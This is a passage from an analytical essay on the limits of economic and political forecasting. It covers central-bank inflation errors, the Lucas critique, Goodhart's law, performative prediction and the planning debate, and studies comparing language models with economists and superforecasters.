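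The count is a little unfair to the forecasters, because they were predicting growth rates, not the probability of a recession. An economist who saw a 30% risk of recession could reasonably still forecast growth. But the early forecasts for recession years averaged about 3% growth, close to the forecasts for other years, so they gave hardly any sign of greater risk.

There were only eight false alarms, which is evidence against the idea that governments prevented the recessions economists foresaw and left only the surprises in the record. However, officials may sometimes have acted before the published forecasts turned negative, which would have left no false alarm to count. Economists may also avoid gloomy forecasts because a false alarm would hurt their reputation, but An and colleagues found that forecasters also missed strong booms, which suggests that lack of information was the bigger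 problem.

### Inflation from 2021 to 2023

Central banks forecast inflation well while it was stable. Bernanke compared six of them on forecasts made one year ahead. The table gives the square root of each bank's mean squared error, in percentage points:

| Central bank | 2015–19 | January 2020 to March 2021 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
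| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

All six missed badly in the same direction, so one bank's bad model was probably not the cause. British gas prices rose by 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022, and few people had forecast the pandemic's effect on supply chains or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2021, private economists expected American prices to rise by about 4.3% in 2022, but prices rose by more than that within six months, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

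Forecast errors can grow without forecasters becoming worse at their job. Buiter and Rahbari (2024) point out that errors in inflation forecasts were five times as large in 2022 as in 2010–19, while the changes in inflation were about seven times as large. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank of England's forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. Forecasts can therefore compare well with a benchmark even when they are far too inaccurate for control.

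Sources disagree about how much harm the errors did. Goodhart and Pradhan argue that bad forecasts largely caused any policy mistakes the big central banks made in 2021 and 2022. The Australian's *Why central banks getting the job done is more important than accurate forecasting* replies that a perfect forecast would have led to much the same sharp rise in interest rates. But with a lag of 18 months, a rate rise in early 2021 would have had much of its effect by late 2022, when inflation was near its peak. Better forecasts would probably have helped, but there is no way to test how much.

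Inside information seems to add little to forecast accuracy. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff from 1980 to 2019 with the private consensus. The staff's mean squared error was 1.63 and the private forecasters' was 1.58. Averaging the two forecasts gave the lowest error, 1.54. The staff's forecasts departed further from recent experience but were not more accurate overall.

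### AI and professional forecasters

*AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) reports that AI tools now do much of the economics profession's research and analysis well. In live tests of nowcasting, they are about as accurate as professional forecasters. Since 2023 the Czech National Bank has run a contest between its economists and a program that averages 1,000 simple models. Both estimate the current quarter's growth on the same day from the same data, such as electricity consumption and truck traffic, and the economists can use all the bank's models and their own judgement. The program's average error is 0.22 percentage points and the economists' is 0.21, according to *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026).

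*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models that searched the web and estimated 16 American indicators every hour before the official release. Over six months, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg on a score that gave more weight to indicators that move share prices. The models did well on production and housing but worse than the economists on consumer prices, the figure that matters most to a central bank.

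In a later two-month test, a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly above the consensus, while the same model working alone scored below it. The lone model predicted larger surprises than occurred and got their direction right 38% of the time, compared with 54% for the team. Both companies have since released stronger models, so AI can probably do better now.

Officials who set interest rates need forecasts a year or more ahead, but there is little live evidence of how well language models make them. Researchers often ask a model to pretend that it is, say, 2021 and to forecast 2022. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a poor test. GPT-4 Turbo appeared to forecast past inflation about as well as established methods, probably because it had seen the answers in training. The researchers then asked it every hour, from May 2024 to June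 2025, about inflation that was not yet known. Its forecasts were inaccurate and hardly responded to new figures. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated forecasters were often more accurate than the real ones they imitated, but the model used may also have seen the answers in training. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the training data of newer models includes even more of the past outcomes used in such tests.

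A neural network built for the purpose looks more promising. In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) trained one on 122 American indicators and re-estimated it for each month of the surge using data up to that month. It signalled a lasting rise in inflation in early 2021, when professional forecasters still expected 3% or less. The professionals did better than the network as inflation fell. Montes-Galdón designed the network after the surge, knowing what it had to detect, so its performance on future data will be more informative than these results.

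That test may not come for a long time, because an economy has few surges and recessions. *LGB+* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods, found that most models that did well before the pandemic struggled after it, and vice versa. Professional forecasters had an advantage when policy changed direction. These findings fit Wiener's complaint about short runs. A more powerful model can make better use of the available history and draw on data from other countries, but it can't add decades of data that don't exist yet.

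### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Air flows over a wing in the same way whether or not an autopilot is flying, but people change their behaviour when they learn how a government makes its decisions. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found in past economic data can't show what a new policy will do, because it may depend on what people expected under the old one.

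Suppose that unemployment differs from its usual 5% only when inflation surprises people:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years people have expected inflation of 2%. An economist who studies the record then finds that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

and the equation fits perfectly. A government that trusts it raises inflation to 6% in order to cut unemployment to 3%. This may work for a year. But once people expect 6% and negotiate their wages accordingly, unemployment goes back to 5% and inflation stays at 6%.

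Lucas wanted economists to model the things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and technology, and to work out from these how people would respond. Many central banks now use models built this way, but the approach has not solved the problem. Tastes and technology also change, and a modeller can be wrong about how people form expectations. Bernanke found significant shortcomings in the Bank of England's version, COMPASS, and recommended replacing or thoroughly revising it. He also advised the bank not to assume that people's long-term expectations of inflation will always stay close to the target.

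Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had made the related point in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. From 1980 the British government set targets for the growth of a broad measure of money, because money and inflation had moved together in the past. The measure proved a poor means of controlling inflation. It grew far faster than planned while inflation fell, partly because the government had also removed controls on banks and foreign exchange.

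People's expectations can also help a policymaker, so neither argument shows that policy must fail. If firms and workers believe that a central bank will bring inflation back to 2%, they set prices and wages accordingly, and the bank can raise interest rates by less. They keep believing this only as long as the bank's record supports it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change people's behaviour even if policy stays the same. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Forecasts may also affect whole economies. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) found that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely where the IMF's earlier growth forecasts had been too optimistic.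 To test whether the optimism was a cause, the study used differences in optimism among the IMF officials assigned to different countries. The reason may be that governments and households borrow too much when they expect rapid growth.

Traffic forecasts tend to defeat themselves, because drivers avoid a road that they expect to be full. Let congestion run from 0 for an empty road to 1 for a standstill, and suppose that

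actual congestion = 0.6 − *b* × forecast,

where *b* measures how strongly drivers respond. Every day an app updates its forecast to the congestion it saw the day before. The forecast stops changing only when it equals the outcome, which happens at 0.6 ÷ (1 + *b*). This is 0.4 for *b* = 0.5 and 0.24 for *b* = 1.5.

| Day | Congestion if *b* = 0.5 and the first forecast is 0.60 | Congestion if *b* = 1.5 and the first forecast is 0.25 |
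|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.413 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.164 |
| 6 | 0.403 | 0.354 |
| 7 | 0.398 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.401 | 0.496 |

With *b* = 0.5, congestion settles at 0.4 even if the first forecast is far too high. With *b* = 1.5, congestion swings more and more widely even if the first forecast is almost exactly right, and from the ninth day it alternates between 0 (an empty road) and 0.6. Each day's gap from the settling point is −*b* times the previous day's gap, so it shrinks only if *b* is below 1.

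Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let *ε* be the most that the pattern of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let *γ* be the least curvature of the error measure, which says how firmly the data pin down the best model, and let *β* be a limit on how fast the slope of the error measure can change. Repeated retraining then settles on a single model if

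*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

In the traffic example, with squared errors, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is *b*, which gives the same condition, *b* < 1. If *ε* reaches or exceeds the limit, retraining may never settle, however much data the modeller collects.

Adjusting the forecast in smaller steps can help even when more data can't. If the app moves its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest figure, each gap is 1 − 0.2 × (1 + *b*) times the previous one. When *b* = 1.5, the gap halves each time, so the forecast quickly settles at 0.24.

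The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same response. Drivers' responses may stay roughly the same for a few weeks. Investors and trade unions learn from every round, so their *b* can change while the forecaster is still estimating it. A forecast can also settle without being good for anyone. For example, the bank's prediction that a borrower will default can be stable because the high interest rate keeps making it true.

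### Hayek, Lange and the planning debate

A central bank adjusts a few policy tools and leaves prices and production to firms. Economists have argued for a century about whether a government could plan these directly. Friedrich Hayek's main objection, in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", was that no planner could gather the necessary knowledge. Much of it concerns circumstances at a particular place and time, such as a machine that stands idle on Tuesdays or a ship about to sail half empty. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories everywhere use less tin without needing to know why the price rose.

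The Polish economist Oskar Lange had argued in the 1930s that planners could do without most of that knowledge. A planning board would announce prices, and managers of state firms would choose how much to produce at those prices. The board would then raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. Lange's board is a feedback controller that corrects shortages and surpluses without needing to know their causes, much as cruise control corrects a car's speed on a hill.

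Hayek replied that such a board would be far too slow. It would have to set prices for long periods and for broad classes of goods, while real prices vary by day and by delivery, and many machines are built to order. Managers of state firms would also have little reason to take sensible risks. Lange answered the point about speed in a 1967 essay, suggesting that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, but this would not help if the figures in the equations were late or wrong.

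Chile came closest to trying a computerised version. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government, which was nationalising much of industry, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a control system, later called Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a program checked whether each figure was within its normal range. If it was not, the factory's managers had a set time to solve the problem before the system alerted the level above them. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to locate shortages and direct the trucks still running, which showed the value of fast measurement. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before most of it was in regular use, so Cybersyn never tested whether computers could plan an economy.

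Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's objection because it can put into words what workers know only from experience and lets a headquarters process much more information. Their theory predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find that early evidence mostly fits it. They also warn that central economic power can become central political power, and that people may invest less in skills if headquarters can copy what they know.

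Critics cite Hayek's claim that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", which the economist Daron Acemoglu discusses in a 2023 essay reprinted by Khaleej Times. Language models weaken the literal version of this claim, because they can use notes, conversations and photographs that no statistician would tabulate. A stronger version is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. A family may not know how much it values a larger flat until it has to give up something else for it. Acemoglu also uses Hayek's argument to criticise existing markets, because the companies that build AI are centralising information too.

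Planners would still depend on honest reports. A manager whose target rises with reported capacity has a reason to understate that capacity, and any figure the planner rewards becomes a less reliable measure as managers work to raise it (Goodhart's law). AI could catch some false reports by comparing them with deliveries or electricity use. The evidence so far is much stronger for more planning inside firms, which can fail and be replaced by others, than for planning by a state that has no competitor.

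### Simple rules, automatic stabilisers and small steps

The methods that have worked best ask little of forecasters. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a rule that described the Federal Reserve's recent decisions fairly well:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap + 2.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. When inflation rises by 1 percentage point, the rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. The rule therefore corrects in the right direction without an inflation forecast.

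The rule needs an estimate of the output gap, which nobody can observe, and a 2-point error in that estimate changes the recommended interest rate by 1 point. The rule can also react too strongly to a temporary shock. At the end of 2021, American consumer-price inflation was about 7%. With an output gap of zero, the rule gives 7 + 2.5 + 0 + 2 = 11.5%, when the Federal Reserve's actual rate was close to zero. Taylor used a different price index, which would have given a lower figure. The Federal Reserve almost certainly raised rates too late, but a rate of 11.5% could have caused a deep recession in order to fight inflation that was partly due to energy prices and disrupted supplies.

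Automatic stabilisers need no estimate at all. In a slump, people pay less tax as they earn less, and more of them claim unemployment benefits, so government payments support spending before anyone has identified a recession. Suppose a slump first cuts incomes by 100, and people reduce their spending by half of whatever they lose after taxes and benefits. Each cut in spending reduces someone else's income. If taxes and benefits absorb a share *s* of every loss, the total fall is

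100 ÷ [1 − 0.5 × (1 − *s*)].

With no stabilisers the fall is 200, and with *s* = 0.4 it is about 143. Stabilisers shrink the disturbance without removing it, as generators do when they respond to falling frequency. They work because the law already specifies who pays and who receives, and the payments stop as people find work.

Caution helps when officials are unsure how strongly an action will work. Suppose the effect per unit of action averages 1, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and a policymaker wants to move inflation by an amount *T*. The action that gives the smallest expected squared error is

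*T* ÷ (1 + *σ*²).

With *σ* = 0.5, this is 80% of the full correction. The economist William Brainard published this argument for restraint in 1967. Central banks usually change interest rates by a quarter or half a percentage point and then look at new data, which also makes a mistake easy to reverse. Small steps become dangerous if the problem grows faster than the response, as it did in 2021 and 2022. Bernanke saw a similar weakness in the Bank of England's forecasts. Staff made each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, which could hide a change in the structure of the economy.

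### Rules against discretion

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued for binding rules without assuming that officials are ignorant or dishonest. In the unemployment example above, a government that has promised 2% inflation can lower unemployment for a year by breaking its promise. People know this and expect higher inflation from the start, so the country gets higher inflation and still has its usual 5% unemployment. A government that can't break its promise keeps inflation at 2% with the same unemployment.

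A rule has the opposite weakness, because it keeps operating when its assumptions fail. The British money targets are one example, and a rule written in 2019 probably wouldn't have covered a pandemic in which governments closed businesses on purpose. Officials need some way to set a rule aside, just as a clinician needs to be able to overrule a formula after noticing a broken leg. Most rich countries compromise by binding the central bank to a fixed inflation target but letting it decide how to reach that target.

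The forecasting record is a reason to keep that freedom narrow. The Federal Reserve's staff gained no accuracy on average by departing boldly from recent experience, and economists as a group have predicted almost no recessions a year ahead. But professional judgement did better than statistical models when policy changed direction, which is also when a fixed rule is most likely to be out of date. At every meeting, a central bank could publish what a simple rule would do, explain any departure in writing, and later compare inflation with the forecast that justified the departure. The Bank of England already reviews its forecast errors about once a year, and Bernanke wants its staff to trace each large error to its source. Even then, with around eight decisions a year and a lag of 18 months, a bank would need many years to learn whether its departures improved on the rule.

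## Predicting what a policy will do

Control depends on forecasts of what an action will do. A central bank can rarely check such a forecast, but researchers can compare forecasts of a smaller programme's effect with the results of a randomised trial. Language models can now forecast these results considerably better than simple averages do, though even a correct forecast of a trial may not hold when the programme is extended to a whole country.

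### Forecasting trials from their plans

Economists often register a trial publicly before it has results, describing the programme, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models these plans and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all with results that first appeared in 2026. The papers cover topics including AI tutoring, support for jobseekers, property tax appeals and HIV medication.

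To compare such different outcomes, Vivalt expressed each effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely an outcome varies between people. If exam marks have an SD of 20, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 marks.

The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or about one mark in the exam example. A baseline that always forecast the average effect in the other papers had a median error of 0.082 SD. The mean squared errors were:

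| Forecast | All 862 questions | 538 questions, after removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

On all the questions, the model's skill against the average of the other papers is

1 − 0.0213/0.0348 = 0.39,

so it removed 39% of the baseline's squared error.

That figure understates the model's accuracy, because the reported results are themselves estimates. Chance affects which people end up in each group, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported one. If *f* is the forecast, *τ* the true effect and SE the standard error of the reported result, then

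expected squared miss = (*f* − *τ*)² + SE².

Vivalt subtracted SE² for the 538 questions, from 19 papers, where it was available. The skill on these questions is 1 − 0.0145/0.0323 = 0.55, or 55%. About a quarter of the rise from 39% to 55% comes from the change to this smaller set of questions, on which skill was already 43% before the subtraction.

The remaining error is still large enough to matter. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 0.12 SD for the model, compared with a typical true effect of 0.20 SD. A few large errors raise the 0.12 figure, so most forecasts were closer than that.

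The models also gave a range for each forecast that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so an official can use the width of the range to judge which forecasts to trust least and where a trial would be most useful.

The average of other papers is an easy baseline to beat, because it combines unrelated programmes such as tutoring and tax appeals. Earlier trials of the same programme should be a better guide. Vivalt measured how well trials of the same programme predicted each other in an older set of development studies, and rescaled the effects to match the new papers. The mean squared error was 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's was 40% lower, but the two errors come from different sets of studies, and with so few papers the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Vivalt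 did not have economists answer the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether the model predicts better than they would.

### Checks for leaked results

To keep the models from remembering results instead of predicting them, Vivalt tested each one without web access on papers released after its training data ended. Vivalt also searched seminar abstracts, slides and the news for earlier disclosures, and excluded any paper with a possible leak. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the papers that passed the searches, but recognised some from the excluded papers.

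The older models provide further evidence against leaks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, had a mean squared error of 0.0226 on the papers released since May 2026. This is nearly as low as GPT-6 Astra's 0.0213, although Astra's knowledge ran to the end of April 2026. Any results that leaked between those dates can't have helped Claude.

Some plans included findings from a pilot study, which are legitimate evidence but make forecasting easier. On papers without pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra still removed about 39% of the baseline's error. A more serious limit is that the trials had unusually detailed plans, and the models tended to do better with longer plans. The models would probably do worse on a policy that a minister has outlined in a paragraph.

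### Forecasts by people

People expect programmes to work better than they do. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from a website where researchers invite predictions about their studies. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results available. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

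This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill, because few researchers write down a forecast for every trial and score it later. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which runs the website, recommends averaging forecasts even when there are only a few, moving the average towards a realistic effect, and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

Picking the best of many similar programmes is harder. An American study of 61,293 people tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise, according to *Megastudies*, a review of such experiments. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. Some of the true effects may have been too close for anyone to rank reliably. In an earlier experiment, described in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), 208 academics forecast the effects of 15 treatments, and their average forecast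 was very informative about the actual effects.

Even a large trial can overstate the effect of the option that performs best. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a test of 22 text messages about flu vaccination on nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients. The best message told them that a vaccine was "waiting for you". If all 22 messages had raised vaccination by exactly 2 percentage points, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the luckiest message would appear to add about 3 points. Duckworth and Milkman advise reducing the winner's estimated effect before relying on it.

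### Simulated survey respondents

A language model can also simulate the participants in an experiment, answering a survey as many different people would with and without the treatment. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 70 American survey experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85 (0.90 for unpublished studies), at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In a separate comparison on one large experiment, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts.

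A high correlation shows that a model can rank treatments, but its predicted effects can still be far too large, as GPT-4's were. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, the same as if the model had forecast no effect for any message. Someone using these forecasts would choose the right message but expect twice its real benefit, and so might spend too much on it.

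*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups that discuss a decision. Zhu and colleagues simulated three foreign-policy experiments, one of which tested whether people take more risks when options are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulated effects matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals and had the right direction in five of six comparisons between groups. Because the simulations can misjudge the size of an effect, Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to choose which treatments to test on people.

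Simulated respondents also predict poorly who will respond to a campaign. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. A government that used them to target a campaign might leave out people who would have responded.

Unlike surveys, field experiments record what people do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a method that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. The method was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models' training data may have included some of the results.

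### Nudges in journals and in government

Programmes often seem to lose much of their effect when governments adopt them. The best evidence comes from nudges, which are measures such as reminders and simpler letters that leave people's options and financial incentives almost unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The journal nudges raised take-up, such as the share of people getting a vaccine, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the government nudges raised it by 1.4 points.

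Most of that gap is not a loss from expansion. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples. An earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), gives the figures needed to see how this works. Half the treatment groups in the journals had fewer than about 500 people, and a typical study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. By the usual formulas, its standard error was then 6.3 ÷ 2.8 = 2.25 points, and a result counted as statistically significant only if it exceeded

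1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points.

A nudge that truly added 1.4 points could pass this test only if chance made its effect look three times as large. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see studies in which chance inflated the effect. The nudge units typically had about 10,000 people in each treatment group and recorded every trial, whatever the result.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. The academic studies used more in-person contact, while the government units more often sent letters and emails.

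Forecasters who know the published literature can easily pick up its bias toward large effects. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials, and the median forecast was 4 points. The median among people who ran nudges professionally was 1.95, much closer to the true 1.4, perhaps because they had seen ordinary results as well as published ones. A language model trained on journal articles could overestimate effects for the same reason, which is a good reason to test it on registered trials.

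### From a trial to a whole country

An unbiased trial can still mislead if the people in it are unusual. Suppose pupils who volunteer for tutoring gain 0.30 SD. If only a fifth of the country's pupils are like them and the rest would gain 0.10 SD, the national average is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14 SD.

Delivery can also get worse as a programme grows. If schools can find tutors for only half the sessions, and the benefit falls in proportion, the average drops to 0.07 SD. A model's forecast of 0.30 SD would match the trial result exactly but be more than four times the national effect.

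Who runs a programme can matter as much as its design. In a Kenyan trial that Tessa Bold and colleagues reported in 2018, hiring teachers on fixed-term contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the programme, but not when the government did. A forecaster who knew only the programme's design could not have predicted this difference.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) considers two further influences, which are how motivated people already are and whether they substitute one behavior for another. A reminder may do little for people who were going to act anyway. Someone who puts more into a savings plan after getting a letter about it may put less into another account, so a trial that measures only the plan would overstate the increase in total savings.

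The hardest effects to see in a trial are those that appear only when many people take part. Imagine a region with 10,000 jobseekers and 3,000 vacancies, where coaching makes a person 1.3 times as likely to get a job as someone without it. Let *p* be the chance of a job for someone without coaching. If 1,000 people receive coaching,

1,000 × 1.3*p* + 9,000 × *p* = 3,000,

so *p* is about 29%. The coached jobseekers have a 38% chance, and the trial finds an effect of about 9 percentage points. If everyone receives coaching,

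10,000 × 1.3*p* = 3,000,

and each person's chance is 1.3*p* = 30%, exactly what it would have been with no coaching at all. The trial correctly measured an advantage over other jobseekers, but that advantage disappears when everyone has it.

Employers might create some extra jobs if they could fill vacancies more easily, so the real result would probably lie between these extremes. Researchers can measure part of this by assigning whole towns, rather than individuals, to the programme and comparing all jobseekers in towns with and without coaching, provided few people commute between them. This doesn't capture changes in national wages, prices or taxes. DellaVigna and Linos did not examine such economy-wide effects, which matter less for a reminder letter than for a large cash payment.

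### The policy choices this evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for programmes such as messages, small incentives, tutoring and training, which an agency can give to some people and not others and which produce results fairly soon. An official choosing among ten such programmes could use a model's forecasts to drop the least promising, then test the rest. If a programme is cheap and easy to stop, and there is no time for a trial, acting on the forecast is reasonable because, as Vivalt points out, it only has to be better than the guess the official would otherwise make.

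Good evidence may go unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) followed up 73 nudge trials in American city departments and found that the departments adopted the nudge they had tested in only 27% of cases. A better forecast won't change a policy if the department has no way of acting on it.

There is very little evidence on how well models forecast the effects of laws and national reforms. Of the 39 studies that passed Vivalt's first screening, 37 used randomisation. The other two, on school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compared changes in places with and without the policy. Duckworth and Milkman note that researchers can more easily assign people to different messages or incentives than to different laws, and that dealing with climate change will require carbon taxes and international treaties. The large trials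 they describe mostly followed people for no more than a month or two.

A government can sometimes get better evidence by introducing a law in stages. It could ban phones in a randomly chosen half of school districts, compare exam results after a year, and then decide about the rest. It can't do this with an interest rate or a treaty, which applies to the whole country at once. A model's accuracy in forecasting trials is only weak evidence that it will correctly forecast the effects of such policies, especially because people may change their behaviour in response.

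## Forecasting political events and the long-term future

A government cannot test a war or a treaty on part of the country first. It makes each such decision once, and the full effects may take decades to appear, so it has few earlier cases to learn from and must rely on forecasts. The best human forecasters and AI systems now predict political events fairly well some months ahead. Evidence about longer-range forecasts is scarce, since a new test of 25-year forecasts takes 25 years.

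### Political experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* He began asking experts for probabilities that he could score later. A typical question was whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract.

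Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reproduces scores showing that the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. Their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years. People forecasting outside their own field did almost as well, at 14% for the shorter periods and 13% for the longer ones.

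Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that experts beat chance, contrary to many writers' conclusion that they do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But the experts struggled to beat a baseline that assumed leaders, policies and economic indicators would change about as often as before.

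Social scientists also struggled to forecast social trends. In a tournament that Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported in 2023, teams of researchers forecast monthly changes over a year in measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical baselines, such as the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of ordinary people. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simple models and started from past data.

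Some people forecast much better than others. In 2010 an American intelligence research agency launched a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock's team entered with volunteers. The project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Each year the team called roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters. A chart reproduced by Open Philanthropy shows that about a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the likelier outcome. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance, and about as accurate as they were four months before closing. In a separate test in 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 0.096, about a fifth lower than the general public's score of about 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

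Tetlock's team also improved accuracy by combining forecasts. Long Now's summary of a talk by Tetlock describes two methods, which were giving the best forecasters extra weight and pushing the average further from 50%. To see why the second can work, suppose three people start at even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that doubles the odds of an event. Each then says 67%. Someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds:

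2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

If all three had read the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 67%. The adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated data. They might ask whether a share price or an economic indicator will have risen by a certain date. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and many concern one-off events. Forecasters see the market's current probability for these questions.

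The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and share no questions with the newest models, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Raw Brier scores would reward whoever got the easier questions, so the benchmark subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions, this is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due:

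adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)².

Suppose Anna says 90% when the market says 95%, and Ben says 60% on another question when the market says 50%. Both events happen.

Anna: 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075
Ben: 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09

Ben has the larger raw error but the better adjusted score, because the market did even worse on his question. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them.

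In July 2026 several AI systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several language models and re-evaluates any forecast that differs sharply from the market's. The institute says the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

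### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The company also argues that many questions reward looking up data, even some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. One respondent to an earlier survey, quoted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, said that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the humans by luck.

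The market price raises a further problem, because a system can score well on market questions by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. On this index, someone who always says 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
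| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
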